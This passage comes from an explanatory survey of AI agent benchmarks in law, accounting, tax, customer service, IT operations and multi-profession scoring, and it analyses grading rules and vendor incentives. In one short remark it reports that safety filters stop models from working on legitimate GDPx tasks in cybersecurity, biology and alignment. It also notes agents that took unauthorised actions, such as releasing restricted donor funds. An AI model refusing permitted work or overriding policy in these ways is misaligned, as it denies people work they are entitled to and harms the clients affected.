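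Two comparisons suggest that the benchmark measures legal research as well as recall of the law. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 42.9% to 8.7% without tools. Together, the models passed 20.4% of questions that required reconciling several authorities, for instance when courts disagreed or two bodies of law applied at once, and 29.9% of the rest. This difference remained after Drozdov and colleagues adjusted for the number of criteria and sources.

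Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first on the November 2026 leaderboard for Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) with 55.77%. Three models tie for second with 55.29%, one question behind. Vals AI now scores models only on 208 private questions. This barely affects comparison with the paper's results, because Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.75% on those questions and 42.9% on the full set.

The field of law matters more than the choice among those four. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 70% of the health-law questions but 45% of the family-law questions, and the averages across all models were 48.8% and 15.9%. The private set has only 22 family-law questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the headline rate likely overstates how well the models handle family law.

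### Drafting, negotiation and advice

Research is only the first step in many legal tasks. The lawyers in Mercor's survey spend 31% of their core time writing memos, reports, contracts and other legal documents. Harvey, a company that builds AI agents for lawyers, released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in 2026 to test this kind of work. Harvey says no earlier benchmark had measured agents' progress on long legal assignments.

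In LAB, the agent receives the documents for a client matter, decides which are relevant and produces a finished document, such as a due diligence memo or a contract with marked changes. LAB has 1,749 tasks across 24 practice areas. According to Mercor's *Harvey LAB* page, an agent gets credit for a task only if its work meets every criterion, because one material omission in a memo can change the economics of a deal. The best agent on Mercor's November leaderboard, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 27.4%.

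LAB and Legal Research Bench both require a response to meet every criterion, but they check for invented material differently. Legal Research Bench checks whether the cited authorities exist. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a separate implementation of LAB with 120 private tasks, compares the finished document with the client's files. A memo that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, meaning a significant claim that the files don't support. Artificial Analysis added this rule after Harvey's studies with legal professionals found that hallucinations strongly affected which documents lawyers preferred.

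Vals AI runs a third version on a held-out set of tasks and warns that its results are not comparable with those of Artificial Analysis. Anyone quoting a "Harvey LAB" score therefore needs to name the organisation that ran the test.

RedlineBench, which Mercor also runs, comes closer to testing negotiation. The agent negotiates a contract over four alternating turns, and Grok 4.7 leads with 49.5%. The 140 tasks all come from three negotiations, two over software services and one over professional services. An agent that handles those contracts well could therefore score high without being a good negotiator in general.

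Advice is the hardest part of legal work to test. Drozdov and colleagues left out client counselling, strategy and judgement under uncertainty because their all-or-nothing grading needs questions with objective answers. A lawyer advising a client often has to ask what the client wants, explain a risk and recommend something that another good lawyer might not. None of these legal tests has the agent interview a client, so their scores give little evidence of how well it would advise one.

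### From a single figure to the monthly accounts

Early tests of financial agents avoided the grading problem by asking for facts. *DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025) has 450 tasks based on questions that analysts had asked at Adyen, a payments company. The agent gets a table of more than 100,000 card transactions, a list of fees and a manual explaining the rules. It might have to work out which card network had the highest fraud rate in 2023, or how a merchant's fees would change if it moved to another business category. Every task has one correct answer, usually a number, a name or a short list, and code checks it.

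The best model in early 2025, o4-mini, got 76.39% of the easy questions right but only 14.55% of the hard ones. Models from that time are now several generations old, so the 14.55% is useful only as history. The hard set is also less varied than it looks, because its 378 tasks are versions of 23 core questions with different months, merchants or thresholds. An agent that learned to handle one more core question would gain about 16 tasks on average, or more than four percentage points.

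If a benchmark checks only the answer, an agent can also pass with a figure that is correct by luck, even one taken from the wrong year's accounts. Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026), from Rogo and OpenAI, try to address this in BigFinanceBench, a set of 928 financial research tasks. Their rubrics give points for the result and for the steps in deriving it, such as choosing the source, period and accounting definition.

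Accountants' work is less about answering questions than about keeping records correct. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, simulate ten companies at the end of a month, when accountants check and complete the books. Mercor built the benchmark with Ramp, and its 160 tasks fall into four groups:

- 61 reconciliations, in which the agent compares two sets of records and explains the differences
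- 45 tasks on supporting schedules and accruals, which put costs in the right month
- 28 comparisons of actual figures with a budget or an earlier period
- 26 data entry tasks, such as posting bills and journal entries

The agent has 91 tools, including simple accounting software, and needs to find and read 7.5 files on average. Experts planted contradictions in the files for it to detect. In one public task, the agent must check the costs that a law firm has paid on behalf of its clients. The firm should record the payments it expects to recover as an asset, but it booked $23,500 in outside attorneys' fees as an ordinary expense.

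Muse Spark 1.1 missed this. It treated the matching zero balances in the asset account and the supporting ledger as evidence that nothing was wrong. It had found the attorneys' bills, but it never opened the document that allowed the firm to recover the money. It still met 11 of the 24 criteria, because it confirmed several other balances and caught a small labelling mistake. The attempt therefore earned 45.8% under partial credit, even though it left the main error in the accounts.

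The published ranking uses the average share of criteria met. Claude Fable 5 led the July 2026 results with 56.4%, and Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes the best models as completing "just over half of the work that a professional would". The law firm example shows that this description is too generous, because all criteria carry equal weight even though the purpose of that task was to find the $23,500.

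When only fully correct work counts as a pass, no model passed more than 21.5% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, and none passed more than 2.6% in all eight. For 58% of the tasks, no model ever produced a fully correct result.

These figures probably understate how well agents would do on ordinary bookkeeping. Benchek and colleagues kept groups of tasks on which three leading models had scored poorly, so easier work is probably underrepresented. They also left out tax, audits, companies with several entities or currencies, and any task in which the accountant would need to ask someone a question. Leaving out tasks that require questions makes the test less realistic. It could help the agent, which never has to decide whether to ask, or hurt it, because it can't get help when the files are confusing.

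The failures were mostly errors of judgement. The researchers examined 74 poor attempts by the three best models, and tool use was not the main problem in any of them. In one, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as written permission from a donor and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. An accountant could make the same mistake with all the relevant documents open.

Scores have risen since. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led Mercor's leaderboard with 71.5%, about a point ahead of two other models. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* shows that the leaderboard now uses 100 tasks instead of 160. As with APEX-Agents, the rise reflects both better models and a different test.

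### A correct answer that omits the deadline

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests agents on tax work, which APEX-Accounting leaves out. The October release contains 50 assignments with a total of 1,789 files, including tax returns, payroll records and a photograph of a handwritten receipt. The agent has to prepare returns, review earlier filings or advise clients. In many assignments, the client hasn't noticed the main problem. For example, one company believes it operates only in Alabama, but its crew log shows work in five states, so it may owe tax in the others.

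In another assignment, a client called Anna plans to sell her condominium. She moved out in August 2024 and asks whether selling in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. US homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. The agent correctly concluded that both dates would meet this requirement.

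But Anna also has to sell by August 2027 to keep the exclusion. If she sells that month, the five-year window starts in August 2022 and includes just the two years of residence she needs, up to her move in August 2024. Each month of delay after that removes a month of residence from the window, so she could lose the exclusion if a buyer pulled out or the market was slow. OpenAI's Astra model didn't mention the deadline in any of its five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus mentioned it every time.

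Whether this omission should count as an error depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Anna asked about two dates and the agent answered for both, but a good tax adviser would have warned her anyway. Surge AI grades for this kind of initiative. The rubrics in APEX-Accounting may include only what the prompt asks for, so the incomplete advice could have received full marks there.

Surge AI's pass rule is slightly looser than that of the legal tests, since an attempt needs to meet only 95% of the criteria. If all criteria count equally, an agent can miss one out of 20 and still pass, but with 19 it must meet them all. Omitting a deadline could therefore fail an attempt under a short rubric but not under a long one. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, a test of tax research, handles this by marking about 40% of its checks as must-pass, so missing one of those fails the attempt regardless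 of the rubric's length.

Even with that allowance, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with only 10.8%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 9.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 9.2%. If each model made five attempts at every assignment, as in Anna's case, these scores correspond to 27, 24 and 23 passes out of 250, so the order of the three is close to meaningless. The low scores are more informative, though a failed attempt may still contain a lot of usable work. Opus 5.5, the model that warned Anna, was less careful in another assignment. It told a separating couple that they weren't legally married, without verifying this, and based its retirement advice on that assumption.

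### Who makes the tests

Most of these benchmarks come from companies that sell products or services in the same market. Mercor, which makes APEX-Agents and APEX-Accounting, advertises more than 50,000 expert-written model-training tasks on the same page as its leaderboards. Surge AI, which makes DAYJOB, sells labelled datasets and training services to AI labs, according to Contrary Research's *Surge AI* profile. Vals AI sells access to 200 of its legal research questions, which are separate from the private ones it uses for the leaderboard. Harvey sells legal agents, and Ramp has its own AI platform for accountants, according to the announcement of APEX-Accounting by Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026).

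A company that sells training data benefits when a new benchmark shows models doing badly, and benefits again when laboratories buy data to improve their results. This incentive doesn't make the scores wrong, and such companies can afford to pay attorneys and accountants to write and check hundreds of tasks, which few university groups could do.

Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) reports that training on fewer than 1,000 expert-labelled tasks nearly doubled an open model's score on APEX-Agents. Another model, trained on about 2,000, took first place in corporate law and fourth overall. The models may well have improved at legal and financial work in general, but some of the gain may be specific to the kind of task that Mercor's experts write. In that case, a law firm whose files look different would benefit less than the leaderboard suggests.

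## What operations benchmarks test

"Operations" can mean running a business process, such as refunding customers, updating staff records or scheduling meetings. It can also mean keeping computer systems running by finding out why a service has failed and repairing it. A benchmark described as testing "IT operations" may cover only business processes, such as marking an incident ticket as resolved, or only systems work, such as getting the broken server to respond again, so a reader has to look at the tasks.

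### Customer service under a written policy

τ-bench, the customer-service test from 2024, has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. Yao and colleagues built the shop around a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has 15 tools, seven of which change the database, and a written policy to follow. For example, a customer can make a return or an exchange on a delivered order only once. The software enforces some rules itself, for instance by rejecting a payment method that isn't on the customer's profile. Others depend on the agent. The airline's baggage allowance varies with membership level and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

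A second language model plays the customer. In one published task it is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. Her instructions, which the agent can't see, say that if she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and that she wants to know both amounts. A successful attempt could go like this:

1. Davis explains what she wants, and the agent looks up her order.
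2. The agent sees from the policy that it can't do both, and works out that the return would save her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64.
3. It tells her both figures, she chooses the return, and the agent records it after she confirms.
4. Code compares the final database with the expected one, in which the return is the only change, and searches the agent's messages for both figures.

An agent that made the exchange would fail, and so would one that recorded the return but never mentioned the $41.64. The rest of the conversation isn't graded. This kind of grading works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran every shop task more than 40 times and checked the ones that agents rarely passed. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, reports that some faulty tasks remain even after later revisions. The grader can also miss policy violations. An agent would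 still pass if it issued the return without asking Davis to confirm, which the policy requires.

In 2024 GPT-4o passed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Sierra, which made τ-bench, has since released two successors. The first, τ²-bench (June 2025), added technical support for mobile phones. The simulated customer also has tools, so the agent has to guide the customer through some steps. Top scores on this part are now close to the maximum. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* page, which collects published results, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%.

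The second successor, τ³-bench (March 2026), added spoken conversations and a much harder set of banking tasks. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes 97 tasks at an invented bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. Each task requires information from about 19 documents on average. The agent starts with 14 tools and can use 51 more only after finding them in the documents. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions require the agent to cancel it instead.

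When the test came out, the best agent passed 25.5% of the banking tasks, and no agent passed more than 13.4% of them on all four attempts. Searching was only part of the difficulty, since the best score was still just 39.7% when Shi and colleagues gave agents the necessary documents at the start. GPT-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 when both searched from a command line, but took roughly nine times as long.

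On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page, Qwen3.8 Max now leads with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The gap between first and third is equivalent to less than one of the 97 tasks.

### Eight kinds of office work

TheAgentCompany (2024) was an early attempt to test several kinds of office work in one benchmark. It sets 175 tasks, in seven areas, at a simulated software start-up, where the agent works by using a web browser, running commands and writing code. Later business benchmarks mostly give the agent ready-made tools for each application, which makes its actions easier to control and check.

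*EnterpriseOps-Gym* is a much larger test of this later kind. Malay, Nayak and colleagues (2026), most of them at the business software company ServiceNow, wrote 1,150 tasks in eight domains: customer service, human resources, IT service management, email, calendars, team workspaces, file storage, and a hybrid category combining several of these. The simulated company has 164 database tables and 512 tools. A human expert needs about nine steps for a typical task and 34 for the longest.

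Many of the policies concern small details that an employee could easily get wrong. In one task, the agent has to attach the right help article to a customer's support case and email the customer a solution. Company policy says to label the article "suggested" if an automated search found it, "resolution" if it proved useful after the case was solved, and "applied" otherwise. The agent found the article with an automated search but labelled it "resolution". It also never sent the email, because the customer's address wasn't in the case record and the agent didn't look up the contact. Database queries written by experts check the final records, and this attempt failed on both the label and the email.

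Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score when EnterpriseOps-Gym launched, 37.4%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 51% in an independent run by Artificial Analysis, *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026). It passed 79% of the individual checks, but a task counts only if every check passes. HR and IT service management were the hardest domains, with success rates of 26% and 28%, compared with 58% for email.

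The top score on Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark* page has hardly changed since July. Claude Fable 5 still leads with 51.1%, even though the page now includes newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra. The unsolved tasks may be hard, but some of the checks could also be wrong, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

Malay and colleagues conclude that planning is the main bottleneck. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 step-by-step plans written by experts, its success rate in customer service rose from 16.7% to 55.7%. But the experts had already completed each task, and they pointed out the relevant policies in their plans. Some of the improvement probably came from this, because working out which rules apply is a large part of the difficulty. The agents also received only the tools each task required, an advantage they wouldn't have in a real company. This seems to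 have mattered little, since adding up to 15 plausible but unnecessary tools didn't lower Sonnet's average score.

ServiceNow calls these results a floor, because it tested the models without the controls and workflow software that a company would add. That may be true, but ServiceNow sells such software, and the claim needs to be tested separately.

As in law and accounting, partial credit raises scores here. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the τ³ banking tasks in its overall index with AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 private workflows in finance, HR, marketing, operations, sales and support. An agent earns credit for each objective it completes but gets zero for a task if it breaks any of the task's rules. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% but fully completed only 41.6% of the workflows.

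### Finding and repairing faults in computer systems

Several benchmarks recreate the work of site reliability engineers by breaking a working system on purpose. A large website usually consists of many small programs that call one another. Kubernetes, a widely used system, starts these programs, connects them and restarts them when they crash. When customers start seeing errors, a site reliability engineer has to work backwards through logs and measurements to find the program or setting responsible.

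*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, May 2026) builds on two earlier tests, Microsoft's AIOpsLab and IBM's ITBench. It runs real applications, such as a hotel booking site, with simulated traffic, and uses software to introduce faults that create 90 problems.

| What the software does | What it simulates |
|---|---|
| Kills a program | A crash |
| Overloads the hardware | A machine that slows down without failing |
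| Makes requests to the operating system fail | Operating system or hardware faults |
| Corrupts part of a disk | Disk errors |
| Edits a configuration file | A wrong setting |
| Installs faulty code | A software bug |
| Sends more traffic | An overloaded service |

Some SREGym problems involve a chain of events. In one, each program is set to give up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times. A brief slowdown then makes requests time out, and the retries keep the system overloaded even after the slowdown has ended. The agent can't find the fault by looking for a crashed program, because none has crashed. SREGym also adds harmless disturbances, such as an unrelated program restarting, so the agent has to decide which symptoms matter.

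Builders of such tests also have to make sure that a fault took effect. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a diagnosis benchmark, automates this check. Its software restores a clean system, checks that it is healthy, introduces the fault and then confirms that the intended problem has appeared. If it hasn't, the software adjusts the plan and starts again from a clean system.

Operations benchmarks differ widely in what they count as success. Only 13 of AIOpsLab's 86 tasks require a repair, according to *AOI* (2026). In the others, the agent must detect a fault, locate it or identify its cause. SREGym requires both a diagnosis and a repair on every problem. An LLM judge compares the diagnosis with the known cause using nine yes-or-no questions, and it agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. For the repair, code checks that the fault is gone and the system is healthy again, for example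 by measuring whether users' requests succeed.

The best results on SREGym were 72.6% for diagnosis and 78.5% for repair. Clark and colleagues tested models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so current models would probably do better. The agents handled ordinary application faults well but did much worse on faults deeper in the system and on several faults at once. When there were several faults, they often found one cause and stopped looking.

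More recent scores cover only diagnosis. In Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026), the agent gets saved logs and measurements from 59 incidents and must list the components that caused each one. It scores zero on an incident if it misses any true cause. Otherwise, its score is the share of its list that is correct, which penalises listing every suspicious component. For example, if an incident has one cause and the agent lists it along with one wrong component, it scores 50%. In the May results, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 83 turns per incident and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%.

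Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page now lists GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2%, just ahead of Step 5 Preview with 55.6%. Because of the scoring rule, 56.2% is not the share of incidents that the agent diagnosed correctly. The benchmark also doesn't measure repairs, because the agent works on saved files and has no running system to fix or damage.

An agent can get a service running again without completing the repair. The service may fail at the next restart because the agent changed a temporary setting, or the agent may leave test files and open incident records behind. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks for both problems. It tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 12 tasks. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, and 38.9% of those on cleaning up. Not every task has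 all three kinds of check, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. Twelve tasks are also very few, but all 18 combinations failed some cleanup checks.

A diagnosis score supports using an agent to advise an engineer, but little more. The survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) recommends giving an agent more authority only after tests at the new level have shown that the system recovers and the side effects are acceptable.

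### Continuing, diverting or stopping

Nearly all the tasks described so far are ones the agent should finish. In real operations, an agent should sometimes stop, and carrying on can do more harm than failing. EnterpriseOps-Gym includes 30 tasks that the agent should decline because they break a policy or because a necessary tool or person is unavailable. The best model in March, GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting, declined without leaving unwanted changes 53.9% of the time. It passed only 21.9% of the tasks overall, so completing tasks and recognizing which ones to decline seem to be fairly separate abilities.

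*DMAIC-Bench* (October 2026) tests this more thoroughly. It is named after the five stages of a standard method for improving industrial processes: define, measure, analyse, improve and control. Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use the method because it has explicit rules about when an analysis is valid. For instance, before calculating how reliably a factory's parts stay within their size limits, an analyst has to check that the measuring instrument is accurate enough and that the process is stable. If the process is drifting, the usual calculation still produces a number, but an unreliable one.

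The benchmark has 97 tasks. The agent should continue to the end in 48, divert to a different analysis in 18, and stop in 31. It has to work out which from the data, because the instructions don't include this. Peng and colleagues also created versions of the same decision that differ only in their data. An agent that always continued would get only the "go" versions right, and one that always stopped would get only the "no-go" versions right.

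The 13 models made the right choice in 92% of the matched decisions where they should have continued, but in only 19% of those where they should have stopped or diverted. Agents completed the correct alternative route in six of 234 attempts at the 18 divert tasks. In 216 of those attempts, they calculated how well the process met its limits after their own test had shown that the process was unstable.

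Many of these errors followed a correct calculation. The models reported a correct test result in 272 of the no-go decisions but acted on it in only 71. Peng and colleagues' automatic score counts any forbidden calculation as an error, even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. This is strict, since an analyst might reasonably calculate a figure and then disregard it. Experts who read a sample of the reports judged that agents had relied on invalid evidence in about 47% of no-go decisions, with a margin of error from 31% to 61%. That is still a serious failure rate, but it is much lower than the 81% implied by the automatic score.

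The agents may also have assumed that they had to produce a complete analysis. When the instructions said that a justified stop would count as finishing, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on no-go decisions rose from 23% to 79%. But its accuracy on all the decisions where it should have continued fell from 82% to 67%, so some of the gain came from stopping more often overall. The other 12 models stayed below 50% on no-go decisions. A company could improve some agents by adding a sentence like this to their instructions, but it would need to check that they weren't also stopping when they should continue.

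Few other benchmarks reward stopping, and only two of the 11 earlier ones that Peng and colleagues compare with theirs have a component dedicated to it. Most benchmarks score a finished product, which an agent that stops doesn't produce. Stopping is also hard to grade because an agent that stops for a good reason can leave the same empty result as one that gave up or crashed. To tell these cases apart, a benchmark needs either matching tasks where stopping is wrong, as in DMAIC-Bench, or a record of the agent's reasons. Both take more work than checking whether a refund was recorded in a database.

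### Results that fit in a database

τ-bench, EnterpriseOps-Gym and the repair half of SREGym all grade the state that the agent leaves behind. Code can check a database or a server quickly and gives the same verdict every time. The agent can also take any route to the right result, which is fairer than requiring it to copy an expert's steps. These advantages are probably why operations has so many large benchmarks that don't depend on an LLM judge for the final result.

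The method works less well when a person has to read part of the result. In a sample task from EnterpriseOps-Gym that Artificial Analysis published, the agent prepares a folder for an external audit. It has to write four documents, including financial records with $47.2 million in revenue, share the folder with two auditors until 28 February, resolve two incidents and delete an old budget report. Five checks confirm that both incidents are resolved, that the folder exists and contains exactly four files, and that the auditors have permission to view it. No check covers the documents' contents, when the auditors' access ends or whether the old report was deleted. An agent could therefore pass with four meaningless documents, and it would fail if it added a helpful fifth, however good the other four were.

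Benchmark builders who rely on such checks will naturally prefer tasks that result in a database entry, but much of operations work has no such result. A support manager calms an angry customer, decides which of three outages to deal with first, or persuades another team to change a bad procedure. Many responsibilities also have no clear end. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes work that is finished on delivery from work that stays open while other people respond and circumstances change. In τ-bench, Mei Davis's case ends when the agent records her return, but in a real shop someone would still have to deal with it if the bottle never arrived at the warehouse or the refund went to the wrong card.

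## Combining different professions and kinds of task in one score

Benchmarks that combine many professions in a single score can give very different results. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, November 2026) reports a best score of 12% across 11 fields, while Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* leaderboard from the same month has a best score of 77.4% across 55. Most of the gap comes from which tasks each benchmark includes and how it gives credit, not from testing weaker models, since Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon took both tests.

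### How four benchmarks choose their fields

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) chooses occupations to reflect the current US economy. It starts with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within them it covers the mainly digital occupations that earn the most in total wages, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert seven hours. The headline results come from 220 of these tasks, five per occupation, so every occupation counts equally however many people work in it.

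GDPval's main measure is expert preference. Someone from the occupation compares the model's document with a human professional's, without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in 2025, winning or tying 47.6% of these comparisons. A document with a mistake can still beat a worse one, so this figure isn't the share of work the model did correctly. GPT-5 did better on plain text, while Claude did better on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, so a version of GDPval with more plain text could have put GPT-5 first.

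More recent results on these tasks compare models with each other. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page uses Elo ratings, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866. Under the usual Elo formula, it would win about 82% of comparisons with DeepSeek, but the ratings don't measure how often either model's work is good enough to use.

*$OneMillion-Bench* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assigns each task a dollar value by multiplying the hours a senior professional would need by the hourly pay in that field. It has 80 tasks in each of five fields, half in English and half in Chinese, and the English tasks alone total just over $1 million. An agent passes a task if it earns at least 70% of the rubric's points.

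*Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark led by the University of California, Berkeley, is meant to cover all professional work done on a computer. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) grouped the occupations in the US government's official classification into 55 fields, leaving out occupations that are mostly physical. Experts then submitted projects they had already completed. Every field has at least one of the roughly 1,500 tasks, but some have many more than others.

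GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, instead focuses on the few fields where Kan and colleagues expect AI to earn most of its early revenue, such as chip design and quantitative trading. They expect the best models to be worth their high price in these fields. They left out government, real estate and insurance, and they call it a mistake to choose fields by share of GDP or from a list of occupations. Their approach may be right for someone who wants to follow the most advanced models. It is less useful to a hospital, because GDPx covers biology but has no category for patient care.

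| Benchmark | Fields | Tasks behind the score | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (run by Artificial Analysis) | 44 occupations | 220 in OpenAI's public set | Elo rating of 1866 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| *$OneMillion-Bench* | 5 | 200 in English | 43.5% passed (Claude Opus 4.6 with web search, March 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 55 | 122 | 45.9% passed, 77.4% with partial credit (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
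| GDPx | 11 | 206 | 12% at launch |

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken first place on GDPx, although it did badly at software engineering.

### Partial credit or full marks

Gemini 4 Carbon's 77.4% on Agents' Last Exam includes partial credit for unfinished tasks. The model fully completed 45.9% of the tasks, so counting only full completions would roughly halve the gap with GDPx.

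In many tasks, an agent can earn partial credit only if it first meets a basic requirement. For example, an agent that writes instructions for a cutting machine gets zero if the tool would collide with anything. If there is no collision, the agent earns points for how accurately the machine would cut the part.

The effect of partial credit is clearest when the same answers are scored with and without it. Surge AI's GDP.pdf has 100 tasks in ten fields that involve reading long professional documents. GPT-5.5 met 76.76% of the criteria on average, but it met every criterion in only 25% of the tasks. The main leaderboard uses the stricter measure, according to Epoch AI's *GDP.pdf* page. Gemini 4 Neon now has the highest score on that measure, 33.4%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* page.

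A strict scoring rule can also make a newer model look worse than an older one. In Snorkel AI's *Grok 4.5 Testing Results* (2026), Grok 4.5 passed 29% of about 2,000 tasks in the style of GDPval, where passing meant meeting every criterion that an expert had written. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6% on GDPval a year earlier, but it only had to match or beat a human's document. The tasks were also different, so the two figures can't show which model is better.

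If a professional will check and finish the work, partial credit gives some idea of how much is left to do, but if nobody will check it, the share of fully correct work is more relevant. The choice between the two scores can reverse a ranking. On Agents' Last Exam v1.1, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43.4% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%, a difference of one task, but GPT-6 Astra scored higher with partial credit (73.1% to 71.6%).

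### Tasks chosen because models fail them

Task difficulty probably explains most of the rest of the gap. Kan and colleagues discuss how hard it is to build fair tasks that models like GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 solve less than 20% of the time. If a benchmark accepted only such tasks, these models would score below about 20% when it came out, however good they were at ordinary work.

Safety filters also lower some GDPx scores, because they sometimes stop models from working on tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking without those three fields, which is a fairer comparison for buyers who don't need models for that work.

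Yang and colleagues also selected tasks by difficulty. They kept only tasks that several leading agents failed, and rechecked those on which every agent scored very low in case they were impossible. As with APEX-Agents, selecting for difficulty makes the pass rate a poor guide to ordinary work.

Selecting tasks this way can also make progress look faster than it is. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks. The builders run it once and keep the 50 or so tasks it failed. Its score on the new benchmark starts at zero, but if they ran the same model again, it would pass about 25 of those tasks and score about 50%. Builders can reduce this effect by running each model several times before they decide which tasks to keep.

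Agents' Last Exam shows how much difficulty matters within a single benchmark. Sun and colleagues divide the public tasks into three groups, partly according to how well current agents do on them. Their best agent, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, had these results in June:

| Group | Tasks | Fully passed | Average with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term (partly within reach of current agents) | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
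| Full-Spectrum (at least one task from each field) | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam (the hardest tasks) | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2% |

The same agent could score zero or nearly 65%, depending on the group and the kind of credit. Its overall pass rate was 24.0%, but this would change if the groups had different sizes.

Revising a benchmark can have a similar effect. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page, which archives the first version, lists Claude Opus 5.5 as passing 38.2% of 147 tasks, or about 56. On version 1.1, which has 122 tasks, the model passed about 53, but its score rose to 43.4%.

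### When the weights decide the winner

Any combined score gives each field a weight, even if nobody chose the weights deliberately. If a benchmark has n fields, with scores s₁ to sₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the weighted mean is:

weighted mean = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

When every task counts equally, a field's weight in the combined score is proportional to its number of tasks. A benchmark with 40 medical tasks and 10 legal ones gives medicine four times the weight of law.

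Suppose two agents have these pass rates:

| | Law | Medicine | Finance | Operations | Equal weights | Law 40%, others 20% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 55% | 46% |
| Agent B | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 52.5% | 54% |

With equal weights, agent A wins. If law counts for 40% and the other three fields for 20% each, agent A's score is 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × (60 + 70 + 80) = 46%, and agent B wins. Agent B takes the lead once law's weight passes about 29%, if the other three fields share the rest equally. A benchmark builder could raise law's weight above that level by recruiting a few more lawyers.

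A law firm that saw only Agent A's 55% average would choose an agent that fails nine legal tasks out of ten. The weights can change which agent ranks first only when each agent is ahead in at least one field, because an agent that was better in all four would win under any weights.

Similarly, the order of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on *$OneMillion-Bench* depends on whether tasks count equally or by price. With web search, GPT-5.2 passed 64 of the 200 English tasks and Gemini 3 Pro passed 57. But Gemini earned $345,300 and GPT-5.2 only $335,900, presumably because Gemini passed more of the expensive tasks.

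Prices may seem a more objective way to set weights, but they depend heavily on local pay. Each field has the same number of tasks, yet its share of the total value differs a lot between the English and Chinese sets:

| Field | Share of tasks | Share of value, English set | Share of value, Chinese set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 20% | 32% | 19% |
| Law | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Finance | 20% | 18% | 32% |
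| Industry | 20% | 11% | 17% |
| Natural science | 20% | 8% | 12% |

Yang and colleagues priced the English tasks mostly at US pay and the Chinese ones at pay in China's largest cities. Medical tasks count for more in the English set largely because medical specialists in the US earn so much. The price of a task also doesn't include the harm a mistake could do. A mistake in a short, cheap medication check can be worse than one in a week of financial analysis.

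The overall scores in GDPx hide failure in two fields. Nearly every model scored exactly zero in finance and in law, which also suggests that partial work earned little or nothing there. If all 11 fields count equally, a model with an overall score of 12% and zeros in those two would average 14.7% in the other nine. A bank would be wrong to read the 12% as success on about one in eight of its own tasks, because the model scored zero in finance.

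### Tasks with one criterion and tasks with ten

Mixing different kinds of task also distorts scores when grading is all-or-nothing. A task with ten criteria counts the same as a task with one but is harder to pass, as with the bundled MRI questions in HealthAgentBench.

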